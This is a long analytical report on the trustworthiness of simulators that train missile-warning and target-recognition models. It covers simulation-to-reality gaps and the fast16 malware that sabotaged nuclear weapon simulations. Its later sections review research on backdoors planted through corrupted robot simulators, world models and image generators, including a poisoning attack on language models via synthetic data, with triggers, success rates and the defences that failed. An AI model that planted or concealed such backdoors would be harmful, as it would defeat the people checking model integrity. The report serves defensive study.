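*The Design of the 1D CNN–GRU Network Based on the RCS* (2023) reports 99.5 percent accuracy on six classes modelled on North Korean missiles. The South Korean researchers computed each missile's radar cross section from every side, then simulated its flight past three radars, which produced one series of values per class for each radar. To get enough examples, they copied each series thousands of times and added random noise, using more in the test copies than in the training copies. The test therefore measured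 how well the network ignored noise, not whether the simulated missiles were realistic.

Two of the six classes were the same missile shape flown 300 km and 500 km, so the network could tell them apart only by the effects of the flight path. A 400 km flight of that missile would fit neither example. Varying the flight paths, as the French group varied the ground, would be a simple improvement.

*On Model, Algorithms, and Experiment for Micro-Doppler-Based Recognition of Ballistic Targets* (Persico, Clemente and colleagues, 2017) describes the open experiment that comes closest to measuring a warhead. It uses small movements to identify targets. A warhead in space spins while its axis traces out a cone, whereas a decoy tends to wobble. A part moving towards the radar at speed v raises the echo's frequency by 2v/λ, or 67 hertz for every metre per second at a wavelength λ of 3 cm. The pattern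 of these shifts over several seconds can distinguish two objects of the same shape.

The team built replicas of a plain conical warhead, a warhead with fins, and three decoys: a sphere, a cone and a cylinder. A robot arm wrapped in radar-absorbing material moved each replica while a radar recorded it from nine angles. The team also simulated the echoes and tested three recognition methods on both the simulated and the measured ones. The best method separated warheads from decoys more than 98 percent of the time on simulated echoes, and did about as well on measured echoes when it had five seconds or more of data. Another method fell from about 99 percent on simulated echoes to a maximum of around 90 percent on measured ones.

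These figures do not measure the simulation-to-reality gap, because each result came from training and testing on the same kind of echo, either simulated or measured. The team had everything it needed to train on one kind and test on the other, but reported no such test. The measured echoes were also partly artificial, since the researchers chose how the robot moved, using the same settings as in their simulation. The laboratory measurements could not show whether real warheads and decoys move that way.

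The team then tested the methods on an object missing from the training data, a replica of a spent booster. The correct classification was "unknown". The simplest method classified it as a warhead more often than as unknown. With ten seconds of observation and a clear signal, the best method classified it as unknown more than 90 percent of the time and as a warhead less than 1 percent of the time. With two seconds, the best method also classified it as a warhead most of the time.

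*Neural Network For Exo-Atmospheric Target Discrimination* (1998) describes a network for an interceptor missile that used infrared sensors rather than radar. It was trained on simulated signals and tested on recordings of real warheads, boosters and debris in flight. It could tell the warheads from the rest, although the paper's summary gives no accuracy. In related work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Resch reports that a similar network found the warhead in 97 percent of 90 simulated scenarios and wrongly picked another object in 5 percent.

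Research on aircraft recognition uses both simulated and measured radar returns, but of different aircraft. In *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025), the simulated set contains military aircraft such as the F-16 and the B-2, and the measured set contains airliners. *Teaching large language models to see in radar* (2025) uses twelve simulated types, including the F-15, and three measured types, none of them fighters. Researchers cannot use such data to test whether a network trained on simulated F-16 returns would recognise a real F-16.

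### From parked vehicles to objects in flight

Some of the difficulty with vehicles would disappear in space, where there is no ground to model. Modelling the ground badly or not at all lowered the French networks' scores by up to 8.5 points. A warhead is also a simpler object than a tank, with no turret or tracks and few loose fittings.

Ray simulators handle the strong echoes from a tank's many plates and corners well. A smooth cone seen from near its nose reflects most of the wave away from the radar, and much of the weak echo that remains comes from diffraction, the bending of waves around its tip and the rim of its base. The French group left diffraction out of its training simulations and still did well on vehicles, but the same omission could matter far more for a warhead. Exact calculations are more practical for a small, simple shape at a long wavelength, so they could fix this problem.

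The greater difference is in what the developer knows about the target. Tanks appear in photographs and parades, and anyone can download a model of one. A warhead usually stays under a cover until it is in space, its coating may be secret, and the other side can change its decoys between launches. Silberman, also at Johns Hopkins, says the usual response is to fix whatever the defender will know during an engagement and vary everything else across the simulated examples. As with plume brightness, someone has to choose the range of variation. The French group could check its range of ground surfaces against 3,203 measured images.

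Measured flights may not be a good check either. In two American missile-defence tests, in 1997 and 1998, an interceptor's kill vehicle flew past a group of objects to record how they looked to its sensor. It could not distinguish some of them from the mock warhead, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Missile Defense Intercept Test Decoys* (2019). The later intercept tests used decoys that looked different from the warhead. A network checked only against recordings of those later tests could score well without being tested on a decoy that resembled the warhead.

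## The fast16 malware, which altered physics simulations

The errors in plume codes, ASSET and the radar simulators were all unintentional. The clearest public case of tampering with physics simulators comes from outside missile warning. The fast16 malware, which dates from about 2005, altered results inside two commercial engineering programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, when engineers used them to simulate explosions like those in a nuclear weapon. The malware became public only in April 2026.

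### Discovery and date

Researchers at the security company SentinelOne found the malware while looking for the earliest Windows malware to contain Lua, a small scripting language. According to SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), one unremarkable file contained both Lua and a reference to another component, fast16.

The name fast16 had already appeared in public in April 2017, when a group known as the Shadow Brokers leaked tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. One tool listed drivers (low-level software components) that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

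In October 2017, someone uploaded a copy of the malware to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne noticed it there in 2019 but could not work out its purpose for years. He and the independent researcher Vitaly Kamluk eventually worked it out with the help of AI, according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, an article by the journalist Kim Zetter. SentinelLABS notes that only one antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged the main file as malicious, and with limited confidence.

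The build dates stored in fast16's two main files are 19 July and 30 August 2005. A programmer can fake such dates, but other details are consistent with 2005. The driver does not run on Windows 7, released in 2009, or later versions, and the LS-DYNA file that best matched it dates from 2003.

Accounts differ on how far fast16 came before Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. SentinelLABS puts the gap at five years or more, which matches the time between the building of fast16 and the discovery of Stuxnet in 2010. Zero Day treats the two as contemporaries, because Stuxnet's developers registered internet addresses for it in November 2005 and someone installed it in Iran in 2007. The second comparison is fairer because it compares when each was built.

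### Finding the target programs

fast16 contains 101 rules for recognising the program that it was meant to alter. SentinelOne's researchers turned these into search patterns and ran them over a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. They belonged to LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions, PKPM, a Chinese package for designing buildings, and MOHID, a Portuguese program that models seas and rivers.

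Such a match is weak evidence, because unrelated programs can share stretches of code. Every PKPM file on the list with a known build date was built after fast16, the earliest in December 2005. The attackers therefore cannot have studied those files, although they might have studied an older version.

Days later, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) examined the part of the malware that does the arithmetic. It found that the code monitors a simulation's progress and then replaces the real response with an artificial one. LS-DYNA seemed the most likely target, but the analysis contained no solid proof of this, and its account of the physical process was only a guess.

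*Fast16*, published in May by the security company Symantec, confirmed LS-DYNA and AUTODYN as targets but did not confirm PKPM or MOHID. It found that the malware acted only on simulations resembling the implosion of a nuclear weapon, in which explosives compress a uranium core. Symantec's researchers told Zero Day that there may be one more target program, which they could not identify.

Reversemode and Symantec both analyzed fast16's arithmetic in 2026 and agree on how it behaves. Reversemode reached its account before Symantec published, so the mechanism is the best-supported finding about fast16. There is much less evidence about who the attackers and victims were.

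### A wrong answer from a working program

fast16 changed the simulator's instructions as the computer read them from disk into memory. The developers' source code was correct, and so were the material data and the engineers' input files. The program file on the disk was also unaltered. The error existed only while the program was running, so a record of the simulator's name and version would have been accurate for every corrupted run.

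The program kept producing numbers and graphs without crashing or printing a warning, but some of the numbers were too low. Symantec found three separate routines that reduced quantities such as the pressure in the compressed metal. The reduction usually started at zero and grew as the simulated compression increased, so the curve bent gradually.

David Albright, the physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, told Zero Day that engineers would probably have seen nothing odd if the values fell by only a few percent. The routines could cut values far more in an extreme run, but a run that went only slightly past the point where the cuts began would have lost a few percent, which is consistent with Albright's account.

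This kind of simulator works in small time steps, as Forden's flight program does, and each step starts from the results of the one before. An altered pressure therefore affects the next step as well as the graph, because the simulator uses it to calculate how the metal moves. That movement changes the density, which changes the pressure again. Symantec points out that this feedback can produce inconsistent results, because the malware altered one quantity and left the related ones to the simulator.

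### Correct answers in ordinary runs

Engineers who used an infected copy of LS-DYNA to simulate a car crash would have got correct results. The malware stayed inactive unless the user had chosen one of a few mathematical models for high explosives. Even then, the main routines did nothing until the run had progressed a long way and the metal was more compressed than it would be in almost any other application.

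This would defeat the usual ways of testing a simulator. An infected computer would have correctly solved a supplier's standard test problems, which are ordinary and have known answers. Its results would also have matched hand calculations for such problems and measurements of conventional explosions, which do not reach the conditions that set off the tampering.

In 2005 Iran, the most likely target, had no measurements of its own from inside an exploding weapon. Albright believes that Iran was then continuing its weapons work on a much smaller scale, using computer simulation without physical tests. If so, the malware altered the runs for which the engineers depended most on the simulator, and they had nothing to compare those runs with. Missile-warning developers have the same difficulty, because they have no real large attack to compare their simulations with.

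fast16's design resembles a backdoor in a trained model, which also activates only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger in fast16 was a combination of settings and physical conditions that the engineers would reach in their normal work, so nobody had to send a signal.

### The same wrong answer on the next computer

Engineers who doubt a result often run the calculation again on another machine. fast16 copied itself to other computers on the same network, so a second machine on that network was likely to give the same wrong answer. SentinelLABS concludes that fast16 spread partly for this reason, and that checking the calculation on a separate system would have foiled the sabotage.

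Agreement between two computers is informative only to the extent that a tampered result would have made them disagree. In symbols,

odds after agreement = odds before × P(agree | tampered) / P(agree | clean)

where the odds are those of tampering and P(agree | tampered) is the chance that the second computer agrees if the first is infected. Suppose that engineers put the chance of tampering at 1 percent and that clean computers always agree. If the second machine has a 95 percent chance of carrying the same malware, agreement lowers their estimate only to 0.95 percent. If it belongs to another site and has a 5 percent chance, agreement lowers the estimate to 0.05 percent.

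According to Symantec, the malware's developers built it to stay inside the target's network. Stuxnet was discovered after it spread beyond the Iranian plant at Natanz and crashed computers elsewhere, and fast16 was less likely to be exposed that way. But staying inside the network meant that computers outside the site would normally have been uninfected. The malware also avoided any computer with one of 18 security products, so a site's protected and infected machines could have given different answers to the same problem.

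Switching software would not have been a dependable check either. Symantec found rules for nine or ten builds of LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. If an engineer had compared the two programs on the same network, both would have been altered. Different routines altered them by different amounts, however, so a careful comparison might have shown a discrepancy.

### What the engineers saw

Nobody has published any evidence from the people whose simulations fast16 altered, and it is unclear whether they ever found the malware. Symantec thinks the output might have looked reasonable to a layman but inconsistent to an expert.

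Indirect evidence suggests that someone noticed the odd results. Symantec infers from the order of the rules that the attackers added support for one older build after a newer one. Perhaps the engineers blamed the new version for their results and went back to the old one, so the attackers added support for it. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal, and the inference assumes that the attackers added the rules in sequence. If it is right, the attackers also had recent information about which version the engineers were using.

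It is also uncertain how the altered results would have misled engineers. According to Zero Day, the false pressures would have led them to think that a working design had failed, wasting their time and undermining confidence in their designs. But when Symantec ran an altered simulation, the metal compressed more than it should have, which could make a failing design look successful. Reversemode had similarly guessed that engineers would think a material was stronger than it was. Symantec does not rule out false success, false failure or confusion, and says that any of them would probably have delayed the work.

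Albright doubts that the errors reached real hardware, because the engineers would have noticed a problem and got stuck trying to fix it. They were unlikely to suspect the computer, though. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zero Day that people in 2005 still mostly trusted their machines.

### Who made it, and against whom

No government has acknowledged making fast16, and no researcher has published direct proof of who did. The strongest clue is the leaked NSA list, which shows that the agency knew of the driver and told its operators to leave it alone. One would expect this if the tool belonged to the United States or an ally, but the list does not show who wrote it. Zero Day reports that the likely author was the United States, Israel or another ally.

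The files contain markers from a system for tracking versions of code that was common on Unix computers in the 1970s and 1980s but rare in Windows software by 2005. SentinelLABS researchers take this as a sign that the programmers were long-serving engineers from a government or military setting, which could be in any of several countries.

The case for Iran as the target is also circumstantial. Albright cites the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium. Zero Day writes that nuclear experts are certain Iran was the target, but Albright, the expert it quotes, also said that one "cannot exclude" North Korea or possibly Syria. Fountain (2026), in *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, used more cautious wording.

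According to Albright, academic publications show that Iranian researchers were using both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN at about that time. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) also judged that many Iranian studies disregard the ban on simulating nuclear explosive devices that Iran accepted in the 2015 nuclear agreement. Those studies are recent, so they are poor evidence of what anyone simulated in 2005.

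American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003, two years before the build dates in fast16. This complicates the case, although Israeli and German agencies believed that Iran had restarted the programme in 2005, and Albright partly agrees. The agreement about Iran among Symantec, Albright and Zero Day is weaker support than it looks because their sources overlap. Symantec thanks Albright's institute for its help with the analysis, and Zero Day relies on both.

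### Checks that could expose such a change

The table gives the likely outcome of each check against malware like fast16, on the assumption that it behaved as Symantec describes.

| Check | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| Repeat the run on the same computer | The same wrong answer |
| Run it on another computer at the site | The same wrong answer, if the malware has reached that computer |
| Go back to an older version of the program | A correct answer, until the attackers cover that version |
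| Run the same program on a clean computer elsewhere | A different answer |
| Run software that someone else wrote independently | A different answer, if the attackers have not altered that software too |
| Compare with measured data | A mismatch, but only if the measurements cover the conditions that trigger the change |

The checker needs to know the clean computer's history. The computer should never have joined the site's network, and its copy of the simulator should come straight from the supplier. The two computers should then give the same numbers when they run the same program with the same inputs, apart from small rounding differences, so even a change of a few percent would stand out. This check cannot find tampering in the supplier's own copy, because both computers would have it.

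Comparison with independent software can also expose that, but it is less sensitive. Two untampered simulators of the same event often differ by several percent because their developers chose different approximations, so tampering that changes results by less than this would go unnoticed.

An easier test is to check whether the quantities in a single run agree with each other. If a flight program reports that a missile is climbing straight up at 1,500 metres per second, its height should rise by about 1,500 metres in the next second. Altering one reported quantity, as Symantec suspects fast16 did, breaks such relations. A false thrust value would leave speed and height in agreement, so the test detects only careless tampering.

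All of these checks work only if they include a run in which the change is active. Standard test problems would not, so the better choice is to recalculate a random sample of the runs that people actually used. If tampering affects a fraction f of them, and the checker recalculates n on a clean computer, the chance of missing it altogether is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of runs are affected, recalculating 300 runs leaves a 5 percent chance of missing the tampering. If one run in 10,000 is affected, the same assurance takes about 30,000 recalculations, or some 4 percent of a training set the size of Stumpp and colleagues' 700,000 images. Simulated images also contain random noise, so the developer must have kept the seed (the number from which the program generates its noise), the settings and the program version. Otherwise the recalculated image will differ from the original even if nobody has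 tampered with it.

Another approach is to look for the malware itself rather than for errors in simulation results. Symantec advises organisations to list the drivers on their computers regularly, investigate any that are unsigned or unfamiliar, and block unapproved programs. These measures can work even when the malware is inactive.

AI has made it easier to examine a suspicious file once someone has it. SentinelOne turned its fast16 investigation into an eight-stage test for AI models, and its *AI vs AI* (2026) reports that two of the six model families completed it, though both made real errors.

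### Missile-warning simulators

There is no public evidence that anyone has attacked a missile-warning simulator this way. That is only mildly reassuring, since fast16 stayed out of public view for about twenty years, and Symantec does not know whether a modern equivalent exists. The developers of fast16 needed unusual knowledge of the physics, the simulators' internal workings and the versions their targets were running. AFIT's restrictions on who may have ASSET would make it harder, though not impossible, for a foreign state to prepare a similar attack.

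Sabotage would be harder to notice in a simulator that generates training data. Engineers studied the output of LS-DYNA and AUTODYN run by run, with some idea of what to expect, which may be how those affected by fast16 came to distrust their results. Nobody looks closely at most of several hundred thousand training images, and a neural network fits them whether or not they are accurate. Researchers have therefore tested what networks learn from simulators that they corrupted on purpose.

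## Experiments with deliberately corrupted simulators

fast16 altered results that engineers read for themselves. When a machine-learning model trains on a corrupted simulator's results, it can acquire a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger. Since 2025, research teams have planted such backdoors on purpose, in robots, game-playing programs and image classifiers, and the trained models mostly passed ordinary tests. Nobody has published the same experiment with a missile-warning detector, and much of the method would not carry over to one.

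### A simulator that trains robots

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) corrupted simulators used for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for doing well, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its reward.

Earlier attacks planted backdoors by changing the rewards. A simulator's developer often can't do that, because common robotics simulators only receive an action and return the new state of the simulated world, and the user's own code calculates the reward. The team therefore assumed an attacker who writes and releases the simulator but doesn't know what task the user will choose and can't see or change the rewards. The simulator's physics stay correct, and the attacker can alter only what the agent observes and how the simulator carries out some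 of the agent's actions.

On rare occasions, the simulator shows the agent the trigger. If the agent doesn't respond with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator makes it perform badly for a while. Because training reinforces behaviour that earns more reward, the agent learns to take the chosen action whenever the trigger appears.

Under the mild assumption that acting at random is never the best strategy, the team proved that the best possible agent in the corrupted simulator always obeys the trigger and is also the best possible agent in an uncorrupted one. The second result is more worrying for a tester, because it means that good performance on the intended task is no evidence against a backdoor.

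Real training stops short of the best possible agent, so the team measured what happened in nine tasks:

| Task | Triggered cases in which the agent took the chosen action | Normal score, corrupted simulator | Normal score, clean simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running robot) | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
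| Intersection (wheeled robot) | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter (robot carrying a ball) | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |
| Q*bert (Atari game) | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger (Atari game) | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |
| Pacman (Atari game) | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout (Atari game) | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |

Each score is an average over five trainings, and higher is better. The largest shortfall, 11 percent for the Waiter, is smaller than the typical variation between trainings of the corrupted agent. For the robots, an action counted as the chosen action if every part was within 0.2 of the target on a scale from −1 to 1.

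The attack's success rate ranged from 25 to 98 percent across sixteen versions tested on Hopper. It also depended on the learning method, which an attacker could not control. Changing the method lowered the success rate from 98 to 74 percent on Breakout but raised it to nearly 100 percent on the three simulated robots.

The trigger in those three robot tasks was also artificial, an extra number added to the agent's input. The tasks therefore tested whether an agent would learn the backdoor, but not whether anyone could set it off in the real world. To test that, the team trained agents for the Intersection and Waiter tasks in simulation and then ran them on physical robots with depth cameras, using a plus-shaped piece of foam hung from the ceiling as the trigger. The wheeled robot in the Intersection task normally waited for another robot to cross and then crossed safely, but when the foam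 was present it drove into the other robot. The waiter normally carried a ball on a plate to a table, but when the foam was present it spun to the left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

These physical runs are demonstrations, documented by video and recorded speeds. The table's success rates for both tasks come from simulation. The team also made the real rooms nearly identical to the simulated ones, with the same size and plain walls, which made transfer easier than it would be in an ordinary street or restaurant.

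### Simulators that are themselves neural networks

Some newer simulators, called world models, are neural networks that contain no physical equations and have learned from examples how a scene changes after each action. A controller can plan by trying out actions inside a world model. Training a large one is expensive, so users are likely to download one that somebody else has trained.

Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, corrupted a trained simulator and combined it with controllers that had never seen the trigger, a small red patch. In four planning tasks, the controllers succeeded in 67 to 87 percent of ordinary attempts, compared with 72 to 90 percent with clean simulators. When the patch was in view, they succeeded in only 1 to 29 percent, because they steered towards the attacker's chosen action. In a separate test on a four-legged walking robot, the corruption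 also lowered the normal score by about a quarter. A tester with a clean simulator for comparison would notice that drop, but someone who downloads a simulator because it is too expensive to train may not have one.

*TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a magenta sphere placed in the simulated scene as the trigger. The corrupted agents kept at least 98.8 percent of their normal performance, and some continued the attacker's chosen action after the sphere was gone.

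### Image generators that pass on a backdoor

A launch detector learns from labelled images, not by trial and error, so experiments with image generators more closely resemble how it is trained. These generators are diffusion models, neural networks that turn random noise into a picture step by step. Developers use them to add training examples when they have too few photographs.

Lapid and Dubin's *Losing Control* (2025), an early study, showed that altering as few as ten of a thousand training examples could make such a generator produce a picture chosen by an attacker when given a marked input. The study examined only the generator's output and did not train a classifier on it.

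Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, added a faint pattern to the images of one class, such as aeroplanes, and trained a generator on them. The generator then reproduced the pattern whenever a user asked for that class. Every image still matched its label, so checking the labels would reveal no mistakes. The team trained classifiers on equal numbers of generated and real images, then added the pattern to test images from other classes and counted how often the classifiers assigned them to the attacker's chosen class.

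The table gives those success rates for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It also includes, for comparison, the conventional attack, in which the attacker puts the pattern directly into the classifier's training images.

| Pattern | Conventional, all of the class marked | Through the generator, all marked | Conventional, half marked | Through the generator, half marked |
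|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG (simple) | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| LC (simple) | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus (finely detailed) | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT (finely detailed) | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |

The generator reproduced simple patterns well when every image of the class carried them. Finely detailed patterns lost much of their effect, because generators tend to smooth away small details. On larger photographs, the simple SIG pattern succeeded 67 percent of the time and a detailed one 52 percent. Those figures come from generators the team trained from scratch. Retraining a public generator takes much less computation, but the attack at first succeeded only 2.5 percent of the time, and the team had to redesign the pattern and the training to reach 47 percent.

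The corrupted generator also looked useful, because classifiers trained with its images identified about 94 to 95 percent of unmarked photographs correctly, slightly more than the 93.8 percent for a classifier trained on real photographs alone. The backdoor survived even though half of each training set consisted of real, unmarked photographs. Mixing measured launches into simulated ones may therefore not remove a backdoor.

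Later work found limits to how precisely an attacker can choose which images a classifier misreads. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) used generated images of road signs, some with a small magenta square. On a set of Canadian and American signs, classifiers trained on the corrupted images were about 97 percent accurate, within one percentage point of classifiers trained on clean images. The three versions of the attack succeeded 64, 87 and 100 percent of the time. When the user generated the images with a faster method, the most successful version fell to 54 percent. That version was meant to make the classifier misread one kind of sign as another, but the classifiers tended to misread other signs with the square too.

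*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that ordinary poisoned text rarely passes from one language model to the next through synthetic data, because the prompts developers use to generate the data seldom elicit the poisoned content. The paper then describes an attack designed to overcome this limitation by hiding the content inside harmless examples. The image attack of Lu and colleagues doesn't have this limitation, since a user who wants a balanced training set will always request the marked class.

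### How much of this applies to a launch detector

The robot experiments apply least directly to missile warning, because their method depends on corrupting the agent's actions and a launch detector takes no actions. Their success rates of 92 to 99 percent therefore can't be used to estimate the success rate in missile warning.

In one respect, though, a detector's developer is more vulnerable than a robot's, because a launch simulator usually supplies the truth labels along with the images, whereas the user in the robot experiments calculated the rewards independently. Someone who controlled the simulator would therefore control both the images and the labels. Checking the labels against the scene files would reveal false ones, but not an attack like that of Lu and colleagues, in which every label is correct.

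Image generators are networks with millions of adjustable numbers that nobody can interpret, while most of ASSET calculates light, blur and noise with ordinary program code, where hidden behaviour is easier to find. AFIT also restricts who may have ASSET, so an attacker would need an insider or access to an approved user's computers. Public image generators are easier to corrupt because anyone can publish one, but no public source shows missile-warning developers using one to make training scenes.

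Another obstacle is that the trigger would have to appear in a real satellite image, where a missile seen from geosynchronous orbit fills only a few noisy pixels. The closest evidence from real infrared sensors is *Physical Backdoor* (2024), which tested backdoors in detectors of objects in thermal images. It used an object's temperature, size and material as the trigger and reached success rates of up to 98 percent with a thermal camera at a road junction and in a car park. Those targets were close enough to have a visible shape, and the study did not involve a corrupted simulator, but it suggests that using infrared does not by itself protect a detector from backdoors.

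An attacker who overcame all this would still have affected only one kind of sensor. Officers would compare the satellite's report with radar, as they did in 1979, and could catch the error unless the radar's software had also learned from corrupted data.

### Inspecting the source code

Rathbun and colleagues recommend using open-source or in-house simulators, whose code can be searched for malicious behaviour, though they note that code analysis is not infallible. For the parts of a simulator that are ordinary code, code analysis is probably the best protection against a dishonest developer, because the corruption has to appear in that code.

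Inspection fails when the program that runs differs from the code inspectors read, as with fast16. It also fails for learned components, such as the networks behind ASSET's ground maps, although inspectors can still ask where a network came from and what data it was trained on.

### Comparing independent simulators

None of these experiments tested whether comparing simulators would expose the corruption, so the case for comparing them rests on reasoning alone. Testing a detector on images from a second simulator can expose unintentional errors, but it would probably miss a backdoor, because those images would not contain the trigger and the detector would do well on them.

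It would be more useful to train two detectors on images from different simulators and run them side by side. A trigger planted through one simulator should affect only one detector, and the disagreement would be visible even if nobody knew what the trigger was. But uncorrupted detectors also disagree. If each finds 83 percent of targets and their misses are independent, they will disagree on about 28 percent of targets (2 × 0.83 × 0.17). Real detectors would disagree less often because both tend to miss the same faint targets. Disagreement over a bright target, which both should find easily, would be more suspicious. As with accidental errors, the comparison fails if the two simulators share the faulty component.

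### Testing and retraining on measured data

Measured data are the best check on miscalibration but a poor check on a backdoor, because measured launches would contain the trigger only by accident. According to Rathbun and colleagues' proof, a well-trained agent should behave normally when the trigger is absent, and most agents in the experiments came close to doing so. A developer who tested only on measured launches could therefore get a good result for a corrupted detector.

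Developers can also retrain a model on measured data to try to remove a backdoor. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that retraining on a small amount of trusted, clean data greatly weakened backdoors in a range of classifiers, even when the defender did not know how the attack worked. Riaño and colleagues had less success with world models. Moderate retraining on clean data could leave the backdoor intact, and retraining hard enough to remove it substantially damaged normal performance. The two studies used different kinds of model and attack, so the newer result does not overturn the older one. Whether or not it removes the backdoor, retraining would use up measured launches that a missile-warning developer needs for testing.

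### Searching the trained model

Other methods look for a backdoor in the finished model. The US government's TrojAI programme supported several, including analysing a model's internal numbers and trying to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour (*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 2026).

Defences have performed poorly against corrupted generators and world models. Lu and colleagues tried two standard defences on their classifiers, and neither worked. One removes parts of the network that stay inactive on clean images, and the other searches for a small pattern that pushes every image into one class. Huang and colleagues adapted these two methods and a third to their agents, and none fully removed the backdoor while preserving normal performance.

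Aiken and colleagues tried to reconstruct the trigger from the corrupted generator. On German road signs, the method found a working trigger in all 15 attempts at its usual setting, but on CIFAR-10 it found none in 15. The triggers it found often had only weak effects. A defender who did not know which class the attacker had chosen would have to examine 512 images for each of the 43 kinds of German sign, or about 22,000 images per round.

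Some defences monitor a model while it is running. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for sequences of events that trigger a backdoor in an agent, then plans around them. This raised the agent's win rate in a simulated contest between humanoid robots from 35 to 53 percent, a partial recovery. *PolicyGuard* (2026) assumes that the defender can test the agent in a clean environment, which is not possible if the only available simulator is the corrupted one.

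### Corruption hidden among random variations

Randomising simulated scenes makes a model less sensitive to accidental errors, as it did for the French group's radar networks, but Rathbun and colleagues point out that it can also help an attacker hide tampering. Robotics developers routinely add noise, disturbed movements and faulty sensor readings so that agents will cope with them in the real world. The team's depth camera sometimes returned zeros for parts of an image near bright objects, and a developer could reasonably imitate that fault in a simulator. A trigger that resembled the fault would look like another precaution. Training may also involve thousands of simultaneous simulations, far more than anyone can watch.

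The team suggests looking for statistical links between unusual images, unusual simulator responses and one particular action, but expects many false alarms to be hard to avoid. Nobody has yet published a working version.

A developer can make it harder to hide corruption in a simulator's randomisation by having a separate program make all the random choices and pass them to the simulator as inputs. An inspector can then recalculate any image with a trusted copy of the simulator and investigate whatever those inputs do not explain. The inspector must leave the randomisation switched on during this check, because switching it off could also switch off the corruption hidden in it. If the simulator makes its own random choices and keeps the only record of them, the inspector has to trust the suspect program's record.

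## What the Defense Department's accreditation rules require

A careful developer could recalculate sample runs on a clean computer, compare independent simulators and hold back measured launches for testing. The Defense Department's rules determine how much of this a developer must do. One general instruction covers all kinds of simulators. A manual adds stricter rules for those used in operational tests, in which ordinary troops use a system under realistic conditions. A second manual covers systems that contain AI, and separate rules cover computer security.

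### The general instruction

Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, took effect on 17 September 2024 and replaced a 2009 version. It applies to "models, simulations, distributed simulations, and associated data" that the department, or anyone working on its behalf, develops or uses to support its work.

The instruction's main requirements are that the armed services and defence agencies verify and validate a simulator throughout its life, not just before first use, and accredit it for "a specific intended use".

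Officials can adjust the amount of checking to the importance and risk of the decision that depends on the simulator. The instruction sets no minimum accuracy and no minimum number of tests. It does divide up the responsibility:

| Who | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Sets standards and publishes a guide to good practice |
| Armed services and agencies | Check and accredit their own simulators, pay for the work, and have the final word on how simulators represent their own forces |
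| Defense Intelligence Agency | Has the final word on how simulators represent foreign forces |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Leads on terrain, and coordinates how simulators represent natural features of the Earth, the atmosphere and nearby space |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Writes the rules for simulators used in operational and live-fire tests |

The Defense Intelligence Agency's role matters most for missile warning, because developers know less about the foreign missile than about any other input. A developer who guesses the missile's propellant cannot approve that guess. The agency can compare the guess with secret recordings and reports that the developer may never have seen.

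If the agency's estimate is wrong, however, every simulator that uses it will be wrong in the same way. Validated estimates are also scarce. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the test office's annual report, warns that rival states develop weapons faster than the department develops validated, detailed models of them. Recent naval electronic-warfare projects had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies. A missile-warning developer may therefore have to wait for a validated plume model of a new missile or go ahead without one.

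### The records and templates

Instruction 5000.61 sets out the minimum that officials must write down:

- when the checks took place, and who was responsible for them
- the version of the simulator and of its data
- the intended use
- the requirements, and the criteria for accepting the simulator
- the checks performed
- the sources and dates of the data, with a description of each dataset
- the results, including the simulator's capabilities, limitations, assumptions and risks
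- the accreditation decision, the assessment behind it, and who made it

The instruction recommends a military standard, MIL-STD-3022, for the documents. It contains templates for an accreditation plan, a verification and validation plan, a verification and validation report, and an accreditation report. Officials write the plans before the checks and the reports afterwards, so they set the acceptable error in advance and cannot quietly widen it after seeing the results.

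These records would help expose many honest errors. If a simulator used a burn time of 75 seconds, a reviewer could find the source, see how old it was and ask whether anyone had better information. A later user could learn from the list of limitations that nobody had compared the simulated clouds with images taken when the Sun was low. The list would not reveal omissions that nobody had thought of, such as the failure to account for the Moon at Thule.

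### Stricter rules for operational tests

Manual 5000.102, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation*, took effect on 9 December 2024. It applies only to simulators that help produce "results for record", the official results of a test, in place of live data that the test would otherwise require. The systems it covers include the missile defence system.

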